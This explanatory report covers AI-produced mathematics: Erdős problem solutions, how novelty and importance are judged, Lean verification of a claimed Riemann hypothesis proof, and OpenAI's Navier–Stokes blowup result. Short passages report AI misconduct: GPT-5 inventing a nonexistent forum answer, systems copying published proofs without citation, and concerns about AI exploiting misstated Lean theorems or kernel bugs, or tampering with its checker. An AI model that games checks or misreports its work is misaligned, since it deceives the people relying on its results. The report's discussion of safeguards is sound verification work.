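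An "open" label is good evidence that a famous problem is unsolved, because specialists would have noticed a solution. The label is weak evidence for an obscure problem, and most of the Erdős problems that AI models solved first were obscure.

### Problem 728: a new answer by a familiar method

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes their first apparent success. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no AI had previously solved an open Erdős problem without help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he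 had made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

This was a different error from Weil's. The model had produced a proof, but it had proved something already known.

Ten days later they had an answer to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem involves factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The original wording allowed trivial answers. For example, if a equals n, the two products are equal whatever b is, so the division always works. Users of Bloom's site had corrected the question by requiring a and b to stay below n by a fixed proportion.

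GPT-5.2 Pro proved that the gap can then be as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many n. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, turned the argument into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates it back into ordinary mathematics. The proof reduces the question to counting the carries when a number is added to itself in each prime base (2, 3, 5 and so on). It then shows that every large enough range contains a number that produces many carries in all the relevant bases.

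Sothanaphan openly acknowledges that the new proof is close to earlier work. Erdős and Carl Pomerance had both used similar strategies on related questions. Pomerance had considered a fixed distance between the numbers involved, whereas the new proof needs a distance that grows with n. After the first version of the write-up appeared, Pomerance extended the older work and reached similar results.

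Tao called the solution a milestone and said the AI had produced it "more or less autonomously". One reason he gave for the lack of earlier solutions was that Erdős had misstated the problem, and the repaired version, which the AI solved, had existed for only a few months. A headline about a decades-old problem would have been accurate only for Erdős's original version, which had trivial answers.

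Problem 728 was open, and an AI solved it. The AI's method was close to methods that a specialist already had and could adapt quickly once someone drew attention to the question.

### Problem 1196: a new method

Price's next notable result, in April 2026, was more surprising. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi about primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21, or the set of all primes. The three mathematicians conjectured that if every member of such a set is larger than some x, the sum of 1/(a × log a) over all members a cannot exceed 1 by more than a small amount, which shrinks to nothing as x grows. Before the proof, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, building on earlier papers, had lowered the upper limit to about 1.399.

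The proof starts at a very large number and repeatedly divides by a prime or a power of a prime, chosen at random with fixed odds, until it reaches 1. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 with a probability of about 28%, by 4 with 28% and by 3 with 44%. Every number on the path divides all those before it, and no member of a primitive set divides another, so the path can hit the set at most once. The probabilities of hitting each member therefore add up to no more than 1. With suitable starting points, the probability of hitting a given number a is very close to 1/(a × log a), so the sum of 1/(a × log a) over the set must be close to 1 or below it.

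The odds come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. Terence Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that everyone who had worked on the question began with "a standard sequence of moves", whereas the model took an entirely different route. The formula was well known in neighbouring subjects, but nobody had thought to use it here. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao, says the literature seems to have overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Erdős.

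Specialists also discussed how much luck was involved. On the problem's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*, Bloom credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price". One commenter there observed that several similar random processes would not have worked, and called the AI "lucky" to find the one that did. Another explained why this process suits the problem so well but agreed that luck probably helped. Luck would not make the method less useful to other mathematicians, but it matters more for predicting how the same model would do on another problem.

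### The famous problems

For several months Bloom had good reason to be sceptical. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make exceptions for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were all famous in their fields and had a long history of partial results. They call the AI solutions to these problems "a watershed moment". Bloom's opinion carries some weight because he had corrected OpenAI a year earlier.

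The same paper reports five more solutions, by a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One settles problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of members has a different total. Erdős conjectured that no such set can be much more compact than the powers of two, meaning that the largest member of a set of size n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that no fixed fraction works, however small, and Lean has checked the disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom think this was probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem.

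### How many has AI solved?

No exact count exists, but the best-known record is a public list that Tao started, which sorted AI contributions to Erdős problems by type. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries. The list is no longer updated and only covers data up to 30 June 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra's solutions.

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
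| AI with little human involvement, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with little human involvement, building on work known beforehand | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalization | 184 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that the list mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and that one problem can appear under several types, so the 57 in the first row is not a count of open problems solved by AI alone. A problem can also move from the first row to the second if somebody finds an old paper that already solved it. Such labels are unstable. For example, Google DeepMind's system addressed 13 of the 700 problems in its study. Jiang and colleagues count five of the 13 as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine.

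A count of solved problems also depends on what counts as one problem, so it can be too high even if every proof is correct. In May 2026 a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, because the collection had split some problems into parts and included variants. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For the other three, it had settled some parts, a variant, or some of the possible readings of an unclear word.

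The totals on Bloom's site are also a poor guide to AI's share. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved and 652 open. The number of solved problems had risen by about 145, but the number of open ones had fallen by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems. The increase in solved problems includes work by people and old solutions that someone rediscovered. AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026, when Scientific American reported that most of the help had been literature search.

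AI models have solved at least dozens of listed problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution, counting those solved with human help. Serious mathematicians cared about at least eight of them.

### How to check that a result is new

The easiest check is to ask a language model to look for an earlier solution, as Sawhney did. This works best when the old paper uses different terminology, because the model can read the paper and recognise the mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in their search, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also describes a worse experience that Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had. When they asked about a problem on error-correcting codes, GPT-5 replied that one of them had already posted the question on an online forum and received an answer, but there was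 no such post or answer.

A reference that an AI search misses does more damage than one it invents, because the miss makes the result seem new. An invented reference is fairly harmless, since anyone who looks for it will fail to find it. Bloom, Tao and others have started to record unsuccessful AI searches on the problem pages, and Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. The record becomes more convincing as more people search with different models, but they may all miss the same source, such as a side remark in a German paper.

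Specialists can recognise a relevant result that no search would link to the question. Users of Bloom's site searched the literature on problem 728, Tao found further papers, and Pomerance could show exactly how far the existing method reached. But specialists have to hear about the claim first, and their memory can fail, as Hairer's did.

Automated tools might eventually help. Porto's program AViD translates a paper's theorem into Lean and tries Lean's automatic proof tools on it. If they prove it, AViD classes the theorem as trivial. Otherwise it searches Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and then its two theorem indexes, and a language model judges whether any match is the same result.

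Porto tested AViD on papers whose authors had withdrawn them after learning that the result was already known. AViD produced a faithful translation for four of these papers but did not detect the duplication in any of them, mostly because of gaps in the indexes. Twelve of the withdrawn papers in Porto's wider collection named the earlier work, and direct searches found none of those earlier works in either index. For one paper, the missing work was a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928.

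AViD also counted matches that it should have ignored. At first it rejected a 2012 paper because of a match published in 2018, and it matched three papers with themselves. Porto fixed both faults, but mistranslation is harder to fix. AViD translated three ordinary papers into Lean for comparison, and none of the Lean versions matched the original theorem, which makes a search based on them useless.

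Even a perfect version of AViD would answer only part of the question. In Porto's tests on real papers, it compared statements, not proofs, and it would miss a paper whose novelty lies in combining known results. It could not have shown what was new about the solution to problem 1196, because the conjecture was sixty years old and the method was the surprising part. Jiang and colleagues describe another tool, PriorProof, which looks for earlier uses of a proof technique, but it searches a collection of formal proofs, and most mathematics has never been formalized.

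For now, the best evidence that a result is new is a thorough search that others can repeat, followed by enough time for specialists to object. Developers could publish the search with the claim. In the case of Problem 333, specialists took only a few hours to object.

### Did it matter?

A result can be new because nobody had cared about the question. The Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", Tao cautions in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some are among the hardest questions in mathematics, and others are asides that Erdős may have thought about for an afternoon. The asides can stay open for 50 years because hardly anyone tries them. In January 2026 Tao estimated that AI tools could solve one or two percent of the open problems with minimal human help. Running an AI unattended on hundreds of obscure questions takes little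 human effort, so the early successes came from the easier problems.

Tao also noticed then that the more of the work an AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. Solutions by AI alone were short and mostly used standard techniques, while the difficult papers came from people who used AI for references, pictures or calculations. This was a fair description in January, but not later. An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof for problem 1196, and the proof impressed specialists more than many of the collaborations had.

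Mathematicians judge a problem's importance partly by how hard other people have tried to solve it. For problem 1196, a series of papers had pushed the upper limit down towards 1, so readers can see how much the AI added. Problem 728, in its repaired form, had no comparable history. The prizes Erdős offered, from $10 to thousands of dollars, roughly indicate how hard or important he thought a problem was, but they are a poor substitute for that history. When Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems for their test, they included many without a prize and left out some with large ones.

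Later use of a solution is better evidence of its importance, because a developer can't easily manufacture it. Alexeev and colleagues used the method from problem 1196 to prove a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which unified much of the subject, and to give a shorter proof of another conjecture that Lichtman had already settled. The method, or something close to it, also helped with problems 1217 and 858. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used techniques related to the unit distance disproof to refute one version of the sum-product conjecture, a well-known question about how sums and products of numbers grow. But reuse alone doesn't prove importance, since the argument for problem 728 also led to solutions of problems 729 and 401. Reuse is stronger evidence when the method helps with questions that people already wanted to answer.

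The opinions of experts with no stake in the result are also valuable, particularly if those experts are hard to impress. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had complained that parts of the internet "vastly overhyped" every individual result. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), he calls the solution of problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Timothy Gowers praised the unit distance disproof much more strongly, saying that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". His comment appeared in a paper that OpenAI released alongside the result, but Gowers has a reputation to protect and others could judge the mathematics for themselves.

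Whether a problem matters remains a personal judgement. For each of their 68 problems, Adamczewski and Bloom required that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. They concede that every mathematician would have drawn up a different list.

Disproving a famous conjecture can also leave open the case that most interests experts. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. The counterexample works in three dimensions and extends to every higher one. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. The headline "AI disproves famous conjecture" was true, but a specialist might have needed to know the dimension to judge how much the result mattered.

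Mathematicians will need years to judge some results. Lean has confirmed GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, but Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet properly digested them. Bloom has already found that the disproof of problem 1 looks more natural in the language of lattices (regular grids of points) than in the AI's version. He describes his summaries of the five solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers.

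## How is a machine-written proof checked, and what can the check miss?

When Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026, he posted roughly 17 million lines of Lean and no paper that a mathematician could read. The next day, the communities around Lean and its main library announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Checking it required only reading the two-line statement of the theorem and running the right programs on the rest.

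### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file builds on definitions. Most of them come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where mathematicians have defined objects such as prime numbers and complex functions and proved standard facts about them. The author can add further definitions, and then states a theorem and proves it. Here is a very small example:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
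```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any whole numbers a and b. The rest is the proof, which here just cites a fact from the library.

Longer proofs usually consist of short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation or to argue by induction. Lean expands these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument down to the basic rules of logic. It then passes the proof term to the kernel, a small program that works out what the term proves and compares this with the theorem's statement. If the two differ, the kernel rejects the theorem, much as many programming languages give an error when a program tries to add a number to a piece of text. The kernel checks only the proof term, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the tactics.

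Every proof also rests on axioms, which are assumed without proof. The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem uses. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a test of AI models on open conjectures, names the three standard ones. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as one, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Any other axiom on the list is a warning sign, since an author could add one that asserts the theorem itself.

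The list also exposes gaps. Authors can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof, and Lean will still compile the file, with a warning. But `sorry` adds an axiom called `sorryAx`, which appears on the list even if the `sorry` is deep inside one of 175,187 files.

A reader can ignore everything after `:=`, because if the argument had a gap, either the kernel would reject it or the list of axioms would show it. The reader still has to understand the statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel can't check whether they match the original problem.

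### The Riemann hypothesis in two lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Complex analysis provides exactly one way to extend this function smoothly to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers spread out. Some of these zeros, called trivial, are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of ½.

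Mathlib's statement of the conjecture has six parts. The table lists them in order, without some of the punctuation:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | Gives a name to the statement that follows, without asserting that it is true |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number (n starts at 0), |
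| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

A small edit can make the statement false or much easier to prove. Without the clause about negative even numbers, it is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. An AI could then "disprove the Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. If s ranged over the real numbers instead of the complex numbers, the statement would be true but easy to prove, since mathematicians have long known that the trivial zeros are the only real ones. Other edits are harmless. Writing `-2 * n` instead of `-2 * (n + 1)` would also exclude s = 0, but this doesn't matter because ζ(0) is −½, not 0.

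The clause `s ≠ 1` is there because of a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions with undefined values are inconvenient to work with in Lean, so authors assign arbitrary "junk" values at such points. Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 is an example. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts that Loeffler first announced the statement without this clause. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and Jordan Ellenberg then pointed out that nobody knew what junk value Mathlib's zeta function had at 1. If it had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The paper describes "a lengthy and quite delicate computation" that found the value to be about −0.98, so the original version had been right by luck. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI searching for proofs might exploit such an oversight and leave mathematicians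 believing that it had settled the real conjecture.

A careful reader would also want to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, and the library provides good evidence that it is. Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that the function satisfies Euler's formulas and the symmetry that Riemann discovered, which a wrongly defined function would be very unlikely to do.

Alpöge's release contains four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and three extend it to a larger family called Dirichlet L-functions. Those three statements were written for the release, so fewer people had examined them beforehand. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the three statements by removing their clauses one at a time. One of them covers only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. If it also covered zeros with a real part of 0, it would be false, because some of these functions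 have many such zeros.

### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

A correct statement in Mathlib doesn't guarantee that the submitted files prove it. Somewhere in the 17 million lines, an author could define a different function, also named `riemannZeta`, and prove a theorem about that function whose statement would look the same.

Lean users deal with this by writing a challenge file. It imports only Mathlib, states the theorem, and has `sorry` where the proof would go, so a person can read all of it. A program called Comparator then checks the submitted proof against this file. It checks that the submission proves a theorem with exactly the same statement, including the definitions that statement relies on, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

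Such tools have to guard against tampering. In Adamczewski's test, the AI models could run any command on their own machine, so they could have altered Lean, Mathlib or the file containing the problem. Only the text of the proof therefore left that machine. A second, clean machine compiled it, and a third compared the result with Adamczewski's own copy of the statement using SafeVerify, an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator. Compilation needed a separate machine because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.

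Ideally, the challenge file exists before the proof does, so that nobody can adjust the question to fit the answer. Porto reports that within hours of Alpöge's announcement in July 2026, others had checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in both Lean and Isabelle, another proof language, against a statement registered in advance.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the Riemann release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the Lean statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement it is supposed to prove, and whether the proof could depend on a bug in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' certification of 21 November, answers all four.

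The theorem's statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained identical exports of the proof. Two separate tools compared the theorem with a challenge file and found an exact match. Lean's kernel then accepted the proof, as did several checkers written by other people in other programming languages. These final checks ran on an export that contains only the proof data, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered with them.

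The outside records are more detailed. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists checks made at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. A checker called nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Two checks ran into problems at first, but neither resulted in a rejection. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, and another checker reached its step limit on five files but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit.

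Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate rerun at the University of Waterloo, which finished on 21 November without errors and included a scan of every source file for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof they were checking. Both published their logs, and other people got the same results, so this is not the concern it would be if their word were the only evidence.

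On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. This surprised people who had been trying to shorten the original, as Jay (2026) explains in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Volunteers had found that deleting unused code would remove at most 8% of the original, and their trimmed version never compiled. Most of the original's 17 million lines developed tools that the final argument needed, including established theories that Mathlib lacked, so a much shorter proof required a rewrite.

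The compact edition is also far easier to check. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine with 24 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein reported on 26 November that the compact edition had passed every check. Comparator confirmed that it proves the five statements in the challenge file, and all six kernels that Comparator ran accepted the proof.

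### When the statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its statement was short and experts had already examined it. Buzzard gives an example of how easily a person can mistranslate a statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural translation into Lean lets a, b and c be any member of `ℕ`, which in Lean includes 0. The translation compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

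Someone who knows Lean would spot this in a few seconds. Other statements are much harder to read because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The start-up Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in an AI-generated library. In November Buzzard had not yet met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

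According to the Xena post, the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This does rule out some mistakes. If a definition left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and no proof could exist. But other mistakes can make a theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to formalize everything as fast as possible, and expect that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

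AI systems have already produced accepted proofs of faulty statements. In Adamczewski's test, SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. When Adamczewski rechecked them with Comparator, it did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean versions were defective. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check, which brought the total to 144. Broken problems may be easier to solve, so these results don't show that the model noticed the defects and exploited them. An AI agent had translated the conjectures into Lean. People had reviewed the 44 that an earlier system solved and found no errors, but Adamczewski did not review the rest and expects that more of the 492 are mistranslated.

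Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture to test whether proof checkers would detect the change. The conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that subtracting the even number from the sum of two primes gives 0. When Lean subtracts one whole number from another, it gives 0 if the true answer would be negative, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered version for every even number from 6 up, and all six kernels accepted the proof. The kernels made no error, because the theorem as written is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

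Sometimes the Lean statement is right but covers less than the paper. OpenAI's October release includes a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw a Lean file next to the paper could easily assume Lean had checked its main result.

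Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the proof in its paper, so the Lean check offers no assurance about the written argument. That is a good reason to read the paper critically, but it doesn't undermine the theorem, because one valid proof of the right statement is enough and OpenAI has one in Lean. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but a person doing a statement check only needs to understand one theorem clearly.

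### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is also software, and in July 2026 it accepted a false theorem. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1 eventually leads from any positive integer to 1. The proof contained no `sorry`. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

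The standard protection against such bugs is to run a second, independently written kernel, but a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that a newer version had already fixed. Independent checkers are still valuable, since a false proof passes all of them only if each has a bug that lets it through, but people need to use up-to-date versions.

Lean's developers responded by supplying more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four additional ones, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, so an Anthropic model wrote one of the programs that certified Anthropic's Riemann proof. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof,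 and both that kernel and nanoda, by Chris Bailey, also accepted the Riemann proof, so the certification does not rest solely on a program Claude wrote.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to find a kernel bug and use it instead of proving the theorem, except when someone had explicitly asked it to. After the checks in November, a kernel bug would be a far-fetched explanation for the Riemann proof. It is much more plausible for a Lean file that only its author has compiled, using a single kernel.

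### Computer checks and referees

A Lean check and a referee's report overlap less than one might expect.

| | Lean check | Referee |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to days, once the Lean proof exists | Often more than a year |
| Cost | Computing power, plus the work of writing the proof in Lean | Unpaid hours of a specialist |
| Gap or error in the argument | Catches it, barring a kernel bug | May miss it, especially in a long proof |
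| Wrong statement | Does not catch it | A specialist often will |
| Result or method already known | Does not catch it | A specialist may recognise it |
| Poor explanation | Does not catch it | Can ask for a better one |

Computers are far better than human readers at finding small errors. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code. Human readers eventually catch many such errors, but a long proof can be too much for them to check completely. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not vouch for all of it. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales writes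 that he values the reliability of mathematics above its other qualities.

Before AI, most of the work in a Lean check was writing the Lean proof, which could take experts years. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions with which any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formalize their own papers. Checking very large proofs still requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. A check is less independent when the outsider has to borrow a computer from the developer, so the smaller size of the Riemann proof, at 76,000 lines, is a practical advantage.

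Lean accepts a valid proof even if it is plagiarised, whereas a human referee may notice the copying. Mathematicians judged the second round of First Proof, which tested four AI systems. Porto reports that in several cases a system had adapted a published proof line by line, including its terminology and notation, without citing it, and that the copying was close enough for a human reviewer to flag it as plagiarism.

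Readers can also use AI models to check a proof quickly and informally. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. This was much faster than journal review, but someone still needed to confirm the reports. If the models had found no problems, that would have been only weak evidence that the draft was correct.

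### A proof that nobody understands yet

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis at once, because many published theorems assume it and now hold without that assumption. They can't yet do much with the method, because applying it to another problem requires knowing why it works.

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) maps the argument in fourteen components, and the outline is fairly clear. Almost all the difficulty is in showing that certain sums over the prime numbers stay below a limit throughout very long ranges, which draws on a vast amount of number theory. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push a sum over that limit, so if the sums stay below it, there are no such zeros. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part below ½.

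The original Lean code comes with little explanation. Jay reports that only one of its files contained any comments, and according to Torres, Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The Lean development proves all thirteen, but there is no account of those proofs that a number theorist could follow.

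AI can help write up a proof, but fluent writing is not always easy to learn from. Tao observes that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ideas. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers know where to slow down. Tao also expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write them up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, accepted the Riemann proof because it passed the Lean check, but he expects distilling its ideas to take years.

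## Who did the work: the AI, its operators or earlier researchers?

A Lean file proves a theorem but doesn't record who thought of the proof. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, credit could go to the roughly 10,000 AI agents that wrote the proof, to the staff who directed them, or to two mathematicians who had spent years developing the approach. Two other mathematicians had used AI to take that approach further, and rumours about their work led OpenAI to try the problem.

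### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. At each point and moment the fluid has a velocity u and a pressure p. For a fluid of constant density, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, write the equations like this:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f        ∇·u = 0
```

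The first two terms give the fluid's acceleration. The term ∇p accounts for differences in pressure, and Δu for viscosity, the internal friction that evens out the speeds of neighbouring parts. The letter f stands for any outside force, such as that of a spoon stirring a cup. The second equation means that as much fluid enters every small region as leaves it.

The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described the fluid. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one solves the problem.

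| Version | Space | Outside force | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeats like wallpaper, in three directions | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Unlimited | Any smooth force | Some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | Repeats like wallpaper, in three directions | Any smooth force | Some smooth flow breaks down |

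OpenAI proved C and D. A and B concern fluids with no external force, while anyone proving C or D may choose a force. All four statements could in principle have been true together, so OpenAI's proof leaves A and B undecided. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) observe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who mention "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without a force, and Scientific American calls the force "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem". Specialists may therefore find the result less satisfying than a blowup without a force, but it solves the problem as officially described. Lei and Ren mention in passing that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have since announced a blowup without a force. If that result holds for the Navier–Stokes equations in unlimited space, version A is false.

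### How the proof works

Any smooth flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations for some choice of force, because one can choose the velocity and pressure first, put them into the equations, and define the force f as whatever is left over. This makes it easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, but the force it needs normally becomes infinite too, so the example proves nothing about fluids. The prize problem requires the force to stay smooth, meaning that it and all its rates of change remain finite, even at the moment the speed becomes infinite. The other terms in the equations must therefore cancel each other almost perfectly as they grow without limit.

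In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, in OpenAI's words, "like spaghetti". The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. On its own, this vortex would need an infinite force. The proof adds small, rapid oscillations around it, and their average effect on the fluid's momentum cancels the infinite part. Further corrections leave only a smooth force. Near the end, the speed grows slightly faster than one divided by the square root of the time remaining.

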